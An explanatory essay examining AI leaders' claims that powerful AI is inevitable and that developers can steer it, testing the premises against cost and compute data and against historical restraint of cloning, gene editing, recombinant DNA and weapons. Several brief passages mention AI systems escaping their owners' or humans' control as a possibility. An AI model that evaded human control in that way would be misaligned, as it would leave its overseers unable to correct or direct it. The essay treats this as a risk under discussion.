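# The claim that powerful AI is inevitable and that its developers can steer it

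## What AI leaders say about inevitability and control

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI, are trying to build powerful AI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work. Some people call this artificial general intelligence (AGI) or, in its stronger forms, superintelligence. These companies are frontier developers, meaning they train AI models that are among the most capable of the day. Their leaders often describe the technology as dangerous, sometimes as a threat to human survival, but they continue to build it.

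They defend this with two claims. The inevitability claim is that somebody will build powerful AI whatever any single actor, or any feasible group of actors, decides. The steering claim is that one company, by working at the frontier, can change how safely powerful AI arrives or whom it benefits. A company that worries about safety needs both claims. If the world could decline to build powerful AI, the company would have an obvious alternative to building it. And if no company could affect the outcome, taking part would bring products and profits but no extra safety.

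### The statements

Dario Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic, which he runs. He has made both claims together several times. In April 2025, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay about research into the inner workings of AI models, he wrote, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." He called the technology's progress "inexorable" but thought people could still change the order in which developers build things, the uses they choose and how they release the results to society.

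A month later he used the same image on television but sounded less confident about steering. He told CNN's Anderson Cooper that he didn't think "we can stop this bus" and that, from his position, he could "maybe hope to do a little to steer", as Duffy reported in *Why this leading AI CEO is warning the tech could cause mass unemployment*. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he spoke instead of a train that nobody can stop by stepping in front of it but that people might steer "10 degrees in a different direction". He thinks competition makes AI impossible to stop. "Even if all six companies stopped, then China would beat us," he said in a Fox News interview, according to ANI's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns of "serious employment crisis"* (2026).

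Amodei gives the fullest version of the inevitability argument in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he writes that stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, is "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company holds back, others will build powerful AI nearly as fast, and if all companies in democratic countries hold back, authoritarian countries will keep going. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop, because the technology is so valuable to them and there is no way to enforce a deal.

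The next paragraph of the essay makes an exception to this. Amodei argues that democracies can gain a lead of a few years by denying authoritarian states advanced chips and the equipment to make them, and can use part of that lead to build more carefully. He calls the result a "slight moderation". PBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026) that by September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down.

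Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever made a similar argument earlier. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), they wrote that stopping the creation of superintelligence would be "unintuitively risky and difficult" because the benefits are enormous, the cost of building it falls every year, the number of actors building it is growing fast, and it is "inherently part of the technological path we are on". They thought that stopping it would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even that might fail. But they also suggested that the leading developers could agree, with the backing of an international inspectorate, to limit how fast frontier capabilities grow each year. Amodei went further in January 2026, ruling out most slowing as well as stopping.

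Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, is milder than either. He shared a stage with Amodei in Davos on 20 January 2026 (Digital Watch, *The Day After AGI*, 2026). He expects AGI, but in the World Economic Forum's transcript he says that what happens next is "for us to write, as humanity". According to Infinity Compliance's *AGI timelines, AI chips, and a race no one can stop*, he would welcome a "slightly slower pace" but thought it would take some coordination. Amodei conceded that he preferred Hassabis's longer timelines to his own.

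Elon Musk has used the inevitability of AGI as a reason to help develop it. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he called AGI "inevitable" and wanted a hand in how it developed (Fortune, 2023). He said one could be "a spectator or a participant", and that a spectator can do little to influence the outcome (Fortune, 2023). He also wanted to keep any one company from dominating. Two years later, he thought AI would most likely be good for humanity but had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the chance that it would not, because he would at least like to be alive to see it (Fortune, 2025).

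Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, takes the claim of inevitability furthest. This loose online movement took shape in 2022, and its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote under the name Beff Jezos. Its followers treat technological growth as something close to a physical tendency of the universe, which people can obstruct for a while but cannot halt. Amodei could agree with part of that, but he and the accelerationists disagree about how to respond. Accelerationists think faster progress is good in itself and regard most attempts to slow or regulate it as harmful, so they have little interest in the claim that developers can steer AI.

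### Three versions of "inevitable"

The word covers at least three predictions here, and evidence for one of them may be no evidence for the others.

The weakest version of the inevitability claim is that powerful AI will come eventually. Amodei makes this prediction when he writes that its creation was probably inevitable from the moment humanity invented the transistor, or perhaps learned to control fire. Someone could accept this and still think it might take another fifty years. The prediction is also hard to refute, since no delay, however long, would count against it.

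A stronger prediction is that powerful AI will come soon. In January 2026 Amodei thought it could be one to two years away and might be considerably further, but he saw a very strong chance of it within a few years. He relies on scaling laws, the observation that AI models get predictably better with more computing power and training, and on a feedback loop in which AI writes much of the code for the next generation of AI. Hassabis acknowledged the progress but kept his estimate at a 50% chance by the end of the decade, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He suspected that "one or two missing ingredients" remained, and doubted in particular that AI could yet come up with a good scientific question or hypothesis, as opposed to solving an existing problem. In a July 2025 podcast transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), Amodei put the chance that progress would stall within two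 years at 20–25%. Since both men give a sizeable chance that powerful AI will not arrive on time, their forecasts do not make it inevitable on that schedule.

The strongest prediction is that powerful AI will take the form that companies are now building: large general-purpose models, controlled by a few competing firms and increasingly free to act alone. Amodei defines powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work by itself for days or weeks, and running as millions of copies at roughly ten to a hundred times human speed. He says it would probably resemble today's large language models, though he allows for a different design. He also thinks the recipe is so simple that such systems almost "emerge spontaneously" from enough data and computing power, which would make the basic technical form hard to avoid. But he thinks the uses of AI, the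 order in which capabilities are developed and the way they are released are still open, as they must be if companies are to steer them.

Separating whether powerful AI will come from how soon it will come helps in assessing the phrase "fundamentally untenable". Whether the world can slow AI down is a question of timing. The remark about transistors and fire, even if it is right, only supports the claim that AI will come eventually, so the case against slowing it has to rest on what rival companies and authoritarian governments would do.

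All three versions draw on technological determinism, an older idea that technology develops by its own logic and that society adapts to it rather than choosing it. OpenAI's line about the "technological path we are on" comes close to this, and accelerationism comes closer still. Amodei's position is more mixed. He argues from incentives, explaining that even simple restraints fail because of the trillions of dollars a year that AI could earn and the politics that follow from so much money. Incentives can be very hard to change, but unlike a tendency of the universe, they sometimes change in response to laws and agreements.

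In the same essay, Amodei calls the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom "both false and self-fulfilling". The belief that nobody can slow AI could also fulfil itself if enough companies and governments acted on it, but he does not discuss that possibility.

### Control over what?

"Steering" is just as ambiguous, because a leader might be claiming control over the company's own systems, rivals' behaviour, or AI's effects on society.

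AI leaders acknowledge that they do not fully control even their own systems. Amodei told ABC News that somebody has to work out how to make the technology reliable and that "the onus primarily falls on us", as quoted in 6abc's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei calls for stronger regulation of AI*. He also wrote in 2025 that developers do not understand how their own creations work. He compared developing a model to growing a plant, because developers set the conditions but cannot predict the exact structure that results. In July 2023, Sutskever and his OpenAI colleague Jan Leike wrote that they had no solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI, Fortune reported at the time. Musk expects that AIs will not stay under human control but thinks developers can still shape their values, according to a comment on the forum site GreaterWrong about one of his interviews.

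Nobody on this list claims control over rivals. Amodei called the suggestion that he wants to control the whole industry an "outrageous lie", as Lichtenberg reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (2025); Huang runs the chip maker Nvidia. Amodei does claim influence. In the interpretability essay, he announced that Anthropic would try to turn its understanding of its models into a commercial advantage, and told competitors who disliked the prospect to invest more in such research. He hopes for a "race to the top", in which companies feel pressed to copy one another's good practices. Musk has a cruder idea of influence, which is that running a large AI company himself makes it harder for anyone else to run the only one.

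AI companies have the least control over AI's effects on society. Amodei told Axios that within one to five years AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. His remedies mostly depend on other people. He wants workers to learn to use AI and governments to prepare, and he suggested a "token tax" that would give the state perhaps 3% of the revenue from each use of a model to redistribute. Rogelberg's *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'* (2025) reports that Amodei told CBS's *60 Minutes* he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI. OpenAI's leaders wrote in 2023 that people around the world should decide democratically on the limits and default settings of AI systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design a mechanism for this.

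A company can succeed at one kind of steering and fail at another. It might make its own model entirely safe while a competitor releases a dangerous one. Or every company might release safe, obedient models that still put a great many people out of work. So when a leader promises to steer AI, it matters which kind of steering they mean, because showing that a company can train a better-behaved model requires very different evidence from showing that it can change what its competitors do.

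### If the bus will arrive anyway, who is steering?

The claims that powerful AI is inevitable and that its developers can steer it seem contradictory. Amodei writes that others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, which is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would do the same thing if a given actor did not. The more replaceable a company is, the less its choices affect the outcome, which raises the question of how the same company can expect to change that outcome by taking part.

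The usual answer is that powerful AI will arrive regardless, but its developers can influence how. Suppose five companies are within a few months of each other in reaching powerful AI, and one tests its models far more thoroughly than the rest. If that company closed, powerful AI might arrive a few weeks later, but without the thorough testing. This position is coherent, and it is roughly what Amodei means by his bus metaphor.

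The argument, though, depends on rivals being ready to replace the company's work on capabilities but not its work on safety. If they would have done the same safety work anyway, the company adds nothing. And if its presence makes them hurry, it makes powerful AI arrive sooner, which is worse than having no effect on the timing.

Amodei's own account of what safety requires also makes it hard to separate the direction of AI development from its speed. He describes a race between interpretability and the intelligence of the models, and thinks a lead of one or two years could decide whether developers have a working "MRI for AI" before the most powerful systems exist. If that is right, how safely powerful AI arrives depends largely on when it arrives, and an extra year would make a difference if researchers used it well. His proposal for export controls on chips is partly an attempt to gain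 that year, and it can work only if governments, at least, can affect how fast AI develops.

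## The argument for inevitability, premise by premise

No AI leader has set out the inevitability argument as a list, but Amodei's 2026 essay and OpenAI's 2023 statement contain all of its parts:

1. The method for building powerful AI is known and simple.
2. The payoff from building it is very large.
3. Many actors can build it.
4. Nobody could enforce an agreement to refrain.
5. Therefore somebody will build it.

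The argument that one company cannot prevent powerful AI by stopping requires only one capable rival that carries on. It is harder to show that no feasible group could prevent it, because there would have to be a capable actor outside every such group, even one that included the United States, China and their allies. The evidence is much better for the claim about one company than for the claim about groups.

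### The method is known and simple

This premise is true if developers can reach powerful AI by continuing what they do now, which is to train a large neural network on a lot of data and then train it further by trial and error on tasks. Amodei thinks they can. The research group Epoch AI leaned the same way in 2025, and its *AI in 2030* states that "compute scaling", meaning the use of more computing power, "is the key to AI progress". If that is right, the premise supports all three versions of inevitability, because the current method would produce powerful AI soon and in roughly its current form. If Hassabis is right that one or two ingredients are missing, the premise supports only the prediction that powerful AI will come eventually. Finding them might take decades, and the result might look quite different from current AI.

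The method also has to be known to more than one company, and some of it is secret. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Companies have reasons to redact too much, but Anthropic evidently thinks it knows things its rivals don't.

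Algorithmic knowledge probably matters a lot in building powerful AI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, credits many recent gains in capability to better algorithms and not just to more compute, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). This complicates the premise that many actors can build powerful AI. If progress comes mostly from compute, the method is simple but very few can afford it. More can afford it if progress comes mostly from algorithms, but fewer know how to do it, at least until the algorithms leak or others rediscover them.

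### The payoff is very large

A large payoff leads somebody to build powerful AI only if the builder expects to collect enough of it to cover the costs and risks. The computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge made an early version of this argument in 1993. He thought superintelligent machines would bring such an advantage that people would stop at nothing to be the first to create them, as Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable*.

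But a technology can be worth trillions to the world and much less to the company that develops it. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, by about 66% a quarter. At that rate, something that costs $100 at launch would cost little more than $1 a year later. They suggest companies can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology drive the price down.

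So developers earn the most by repeatedly being first, which gives them a reason to hurry. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* similarly concludes that companies have to keep improving their models to keep a market advantage. The premise therefore supports the prediction that powerful AI will come soon, as long as investors keep paying. If investors decided the premium was too short-lived to repay them, a large benefit to society would not by itself keep the work going at the same speed.

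Expected danger also lowers the payoff. A developer who thought powerful AI would probably kill everyone, themselves included, would have no selfish reason to build it. In game-theoretic models of racing, however, developers who expect a smaller risk may still continue.

### Many actors can build it

Falling costs are the best evidence for this premise. Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, tracked the lowest price of reaching a given score on five standard tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The price fell by about 47% a quarter on average, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

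How fast prices fall depends on the test. Roodman and Bye found falls of 7- to 10-fold a year on game-based puzzles and 16- to 19-fold on mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates, including one of about 3-fold a year on a mathematics test and another of 10- to 1,000-fold, depending on the level of performance. Nils Lehr, a reader who commented on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that AI companies sell at a loss, so investor subsidies may account for some of the fall. Even a much slower decline would soon put today's capabilities within reach of many people. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

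Training a strong model also takes less compute than outsiders had assumed. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do very roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 25,000 of them would perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. Many large companies and governments could pay for a training run of that size.

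Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 developers will have trained between 103 and 306 models using more than 10²⁵ operations each, the level at which extra duties apply under the European Union's AI Act. The forecast counts models rather than companies, so a few companies could account for most of the total.

The evidence against the premise is that costs are rising at the frontier. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front and another $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Anyone who wants to match the leaders has to pay for that growth, even as last year's capabilities get cheaper.

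The supply of chips is narrower still. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits, and TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make most of the leading AI chips. Amodei names China most often as the rival that would carry on. According to research summarised in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026), China is more exposed than the United States to disruptions in this supply chain. Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, which runs on the company's own chips, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (Epoch AI's *Our latest work*).

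OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, and even with the AI labs inside Google and Meta added, the total was probably under half (Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*). The rest is enough in principle for several more frontier developers, but they would have to gather chips that are spread among many owners. Epoch AI also thinks the top labs may take a much larger share within a few years.

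### Why cheap copies are not cheap progress

The 13-fold figure measures the price of running a model at a level of performance that some model has already reached, not the cost of reaching a new level. In Roodman and Bye's example, OpenAI set the original price of the science test and later made it 725 times cheaper.

Developers who imitate an existing model have large advantages over the one that built it. They know the goal is achievable and roughly which approach worked, and they can often train a new model on the old one's answers. These advantages don't extend to capabilities that nobody has yet produced. If one frontier developer stopped, imitators could still copy the others, but if all of them stopped, imitators would run out of models to copy and would have to fund the original research themselves.

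Discovering better algorithms takes a lot of compute, partly because researchers need it to run experiments. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of AI progress, but lists compute for experiments among the inputs to algorithmic progress. Some improvements also work only at scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a new design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A small laboratory that tested this design would see almost no benefit and might well discard it.

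Kaplan's figure is a similarly limited guide to what a newcomer would need. It covers the training of released models but not the experiments behind them. It also describes only "most" models, so the largest may have used more. And McCandlish said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers. If so, a less skilled developer would need more compute for the same result.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) argues that open models threaten the frontier companies less than they seem to, because frontier models are also getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

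Many actors can build roughly what the leaders had a year ago, but only a handful can build what comes next. That is still enough companies to make any one of them replaceable, but few enough that an agreement to hold back would need only a few parties.

### Nobody could enforce an agreement

This premise holds only if some capable actor could cheat undetected, or if the others could do little about it. Small training runs make cheating easier. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) thought Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. One proposal, Plan A, would let developers publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be watching every computing cluster big enough to exploit them. If a frontier model needs 10²⁶ operations or fewer, inspectors would have many more clusters to watch.

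Smuggling makes the problem worse. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia. Even at $50,000 each, that would be 60,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the four-month example above.

Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, was less worried. He pointed out that the risk depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities need. He supposed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5.0 model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those assumptions, a model of the same strength would still take 10²⁶ operations, and a stronger one more. These figures are guesses, since Anthropic has not published the number for Fable.

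A fixed limit on compute would also weaken over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take less than 3 × 10²⁴ in two years, and inspectors would have to lower the limit repeatedly. According to IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June 2026 that regulation of large developers start at 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁶.

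All this makes it hard to believe that an agreement could last forever, and only a permanent one would refute the prediction that powerful AI will come eventually. But an agreement that held for five or ten years would refute the prediction that it will come soon. Over that shorter period, the concentration of chips and capital counts heavily against the premise, as does the fact that societies have restrained some useful technologies before.

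### Competition does the choosing

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. People who can build something profitable might decide not to, even if nobody can stop them. The argument also needs a reason to think that enough of them will build it.

In a 2015 article on technological determinism, the political scientist Allan Dafoe separated two kinds of claim that people tend to lump together. One kind is about autonomy, meaning how far technology develops without anyone directing it, and the other is about how strongly technology shapes society. A person can accept one and reject the other. Dafoe also argued that determinists and their critics can both be right, depending on the scale at which they look. Engineers, companies and governments make real choices about technology, but many of those choices matter much less across whole civilisations and long periods.

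Dafoe attributes this difference to selection by military and economic competition. Societies try different technologies and different ways of organising themselves around them. Some combinations make a society richer or better at war. Other societies then copy these combinations, or lose wealth, territory or independence until they matter less. After enough rounds, the surviving societies resemble one another, even if few people wanted the result.

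Dafoe's argument supports inevitability much better than the accelerationists' appeal to the physics of the universe, because it identifies a cause and what could weaken it. Selection needs competitors who can gain by defecting, so it weakens if the strongest ones agree to hold back and can check on each other. Selection also takes time, and a pattern that appears over a century is compatible with a twenty-year delay. The argument is therefore good support for the claim that powerful AI will arrive eventually, but weak support for the claim that it will arrive soon. Competition favours AI that makes its owner stronger and would not favour AI that escapes its owner's control, though competitors might discover the difference too late.

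Critics of determinism put more weight on choice. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, borrows a metaphor from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology "opens the door" and people decide whether to walk through. People make a choice when they invent something and another when they adopt it. This is a fair description of individual decisions, but it doesn't answer Dafoe's argument. A country that forgoes a technology may lose to one that doesn't, and knowing this will affect what it chooses.

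### What simultaneous inventions show

Other evidence comes from inventions that several people made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 of them and concludes that inventions do not depend on any single inventor and are inevitable once their preconditions exist. Kelly (2010) quotes its example of at least six men who each claimed to have applied electricity to the railroad independently. "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" Ogburn and Thomas asked. The sociologist Robert Merton agreed with much of this, writing in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators turn to the problem.

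A list of discoveries that several people made independently cannot show how common such discoveries are, because it leaves out everything that only one person discovered. Matt Clancy's review *How common is independent discovery?*, published on New Things Under the Sun, looks for estimates of the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to their current project, which implies a risk of about 2.5% over the life of a project. A study of structural biology, a field that registers nearly all its results, found that more than one team had independently worked on 2.9% of proteins. For US patents the figure was around 0.02%.

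Clancy then asks how long a discovery would be delayed if its discoverer gave up. If the chance that somebody else makes it is 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has made it after twenty years is between 0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰, or roughly 54–67%, so most discoveries would still be missing a generation later. But scientists crowd into problems they expect to be important. If that raises the chance to 10% a year, the probability that nobody succeeds in twenty years drops to 0.9²⁰, about 12%. Clancy concludes that the main lines of science and technology would have developed in much the same way without any particular discoverer, though the smaller details could easily have been different.

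Periods when scientists were isolated from each other support the same conclusion. During the First World War, citations to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and scientists on the two sides drifted towards different topics. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed subfields that Americans barely worked on. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for twenty years when he learned, around 1990, that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on similar problems.

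If any technology is bound to be discovered eventually, powerful AI is. Its importance is obvious in advance and several well-funded companies are pursuing it, so losing any one of them would probably not prevent its discovery. The large language model, the order in which capabilities appear and the methods for making AI safe seem less inevitable. The history of invention therefore supports the claim that powerful AI will arrive eventually far better than the claim that it must take the form companies are now building.

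It also provides little evidence about deliberate restraint, since the men who electrified the railroad were all trying to do it and nobody had asked them to stop. Ogburn and Thomas's claim applies only when the preconditions are in place. For powerful AI, these include enormous quantities of advanced chips, which exist only because companies and governments keep choosing to pay for them.

### Why forecasters still disagree

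Fisher and Severini think that technical facts explain surprisingly little of the disagreement about AI's future. They study a related question, whether AI will transform society, and divide the participants in that debate into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". In their account, the two camps differ mainly over whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time frame a prediction should cover and how technology develops in the long run. People answer these questions largely from their views of history. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited AI researchers, has attributed the split between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

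Fisher and Severini distinguish a strong version of transformationalism, which treats the transformation as certain, from a weak one, which treats it as likely. Vinge held the strong version. In 1983, he was surer that the transformation would come than how, and wrote that the technical process could not yet be predicted but was "not important". The inventor Ray Kurzweil went further. He accepts that each technology levels off, but argues that another then takes over, so that progress as a whole stays exponential. He traces this pattern back to the Big Bang. On this view, the failure of today's language models would not be evidence against inevitability, because another technology would replace them.

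The philosopher Nick Bostrom held the weak version. He wrote in 2009 that technological trends would have to continue and superintelligence would have to be feasible, and that both were likely but not guaranteed. Similarly, most of the evidence for the five-step argument can show that powerful AI is very probable, but not that it is inevitable.

Forecasters have had much more to measure since Fisher and Severini published in January 2025. Prices, training compute and benchmark scores now bear directly on how soon powerful AI might arrive, so that part of the dispute has become more technical than Fisher and Severini allowed. But more data has not always brought agreement. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that a measure of how well OpenAI's models predict text has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Progress on measures of what the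 models can do did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree on why.

Beliefs about the future also affect whether the premises are true. Fisher and Severini argue that believing in a coming transformation creates pressure to achieve it first. Jedlička compares such beliefs to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and make it fail. Investors pay $38 billion for a data center partly because they expect powerful AI and want a share of the profits, and the data center then makes powerful AI easier to build.

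## Whether societies have stopped or delayed useful technologies

Katja Grace, who studies the risks of AI, thinks people have often held back valuable technologies for long periods, which would count against the claim that nobody can. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that she guesses are worth a lot of money but that people have developed or adopted far more slowly than they could have, out of concern for safety or ethics. Her examples include nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and much of medical research. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

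In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, describes technologies that governments abandoned: weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, an early Soviet version of the internet and a planned bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He has gathered about 160 candidate cases of delay or restraint, though he says many need much more analysis. The journalist Garrison Lovely used similar examples in The Guardian's *Human-level AI is not inevitable. We have the power to change course* (2025) to argue that no technology is inevitable, "not even something as tempting as AGI".

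Some cases are weaker than others. Maas suggests that buyers in the early 1900s chose petrol cars over electric ones because they thought petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries may explain the choice better. Whether a case counts against the inevitability claim depends on who wanted the technology, what held it back, for how long, and what went ahead anyway.

### Cloning and gene-edited babies

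People once talked about human cloning much as AI leaders now talk about AI. After scientists in Edinburgh announced the birth of Dolly the cloned sheep in 1997, the physicist Richard Seed said he would clone a human. In 1998 he wrote, "Cloning is inevitable. If I don't do it, someone else will" (quoted in Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability*). In February 2001, *WIRED* magazine predicted on its cover that someone would clone a human within 12 months. The president of a cloning company told the magazine it had probably happened already, because it was "too bloody easy".

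Cloning humans was technically difficult for years. *Human reproductive cloning* (Greely, 2020) reports that researchers first cloned human embryos in 2013, and that a Chinese group reported the first cloned monkeys in 2018, with two live births from about 80 embryos. By then researchers had overcome the main scientific obstacles, but Greely, a law professor at Stanford, knew of nobody who had even tried to make a cloned baby.

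The law explains only part of this. The FDA stopped a laboratory in West Virginia that belonged to the Raëlians, a religious group that believed aliens had told it to clone people. Many countries banned human cloning, but many others never did. The United Nations spent four years trying to agree on a treaty and settled in 2005 for a non-binding declaration, with 84 states in favor, 34 against and 37 abstaining (Langlois 2017, *The global governance of human cloning*).

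Karpf puts more weight on how science works. Cloning Dolly took 277 attempts, and a secret human project would have needed a whole team willing to deceive their university and risk their careers. Demand was also low. Researchers had wanted cloned embryos as a source of stem cells, but from 2007 they could make similar cells from human skin, without eggs or embryos. Greely calls the absence of would-be cloners a mystery, but he also said in Live Science's *Why haven't we cloned a human yet?* that he saw "no good reason" to make human clones. The human cloning case therefore refutes the idea that people will do whatever they can do, but it is weaker evidence about technologies that many people want to buy.

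Gene editing of embryos is a slightly harder test, because more people want it and someone has already done it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third edited child followed. China restricted the practice only through guidelines, which are easier to change and harder to enforce than laws. *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* cites a survey of 39 countries, 25 of which had banned human genome editing by law. A court sentenced He to three years in prison for illegal medical practice.

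In the United States, the main barrier to embryo editing is a passage of roughly 100 words that Congress has attached to its spending bills every year for about a decade. It stops the FDA from considering trials that involve edited embryos. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) quotes Ben Hurlbut, who studies science and society at Arizona State University, as saying that the passage has "held a line" and given time for debate, though he thinks the debate still has a long way to go.

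Societies have given up fairly little medical benefit by holding back from heritable embryo editing. Most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened and implant a healthy one. Undark cites a 2019 estimate for 19 single-gene disorders that editing could help with fewer than a dozen births a year in the United States. If "enhancement", such as greater intelligence, worked, selling it could create a far larger market. Several startups now want to edit embryos, and some people in the field have discussed working in countries with looser rules. In response, three gene-therapy organisations repeated their call for a ten-year moratorium in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025).

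Making gene-edited babies was still illegal in the United States in September 2026, when the startup Origin Genomics was trying to show that the benefits outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*). The headline of a profile of its founder, Cathy Tie, expresses a view similar to Seed's (Kleeman, 2026, *‘There is no way to stop this’*). She may be right, but people have so far held the technology back for eight years since He Jiankui showed that it was possible.

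### The pause on recombinant DNA

Molecular biologists restrained themselves in the 1970s, when they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. They very much wanted this technique, known as recombinant DNA, but some of them worried about creating dangerous microbes. In 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter safety rules for more dangerous experiments, and to keep the riskiest experiments off limits.

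The broad pause lasted less than a year. The US National Institutes of Health turned the rules into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. By 1982 regulators had approved human insulin made by modified bacteria for sale.

For that reason, Asilomar is a good example of pacing, which means slowing a technology so that safety work can keep up, but a poor one of prevention. It was also an easy case because the experts were few and mostly knew one another, public agencies paid for much of their work and could withhold the money, and hardly any industry existed to object. AI researchers in 2026, by contrast, mostly work for companies whose income depends on the next model.

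### Weapons that states gave up, and one they hid

Military technologies are a stronger test of the inevitability claim, because a state that gives up a weapon may face an enemy that kept it.

President Nixon announced in 1969 that the United States would abandon biological weapons, and his government destroyed its stocks. Most countries have since joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans them but provides for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Haydn Belfield, who studies catastrophic risks, writes in *Are you really in a race?* that Soviet leaders did this at least partly because they wrongly assumed the Americans were cheating too. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow did not admit the cause until 1992.

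People who think slowing AI would only give the lead to a less scrupulous rival can cite this case. But the United States did not restart its own programme, and it lost little by giving it up, since it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and germs are hard to aim. A government that expected powerful AI to decide the balance of power would find it much harder to tolerate a rival's cheating.

The record on nuclear weapons is mixed. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and both countries built enormous arsenals. The plan would have left the United States as the only country that had built a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's technological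 lead.

Efforts at restraint worked far better on countries that did not yet have the bomb. According to Maas, states started or considered 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although many analysts in the 1960s and 1970s expected every country that could build them to do so. Lovely credits deliberate diplomacy, including the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Alliances also helped, because countries under American protection had less need for their own bomb. The United States and China, whose restraint on AI would matter most, have no such protector.

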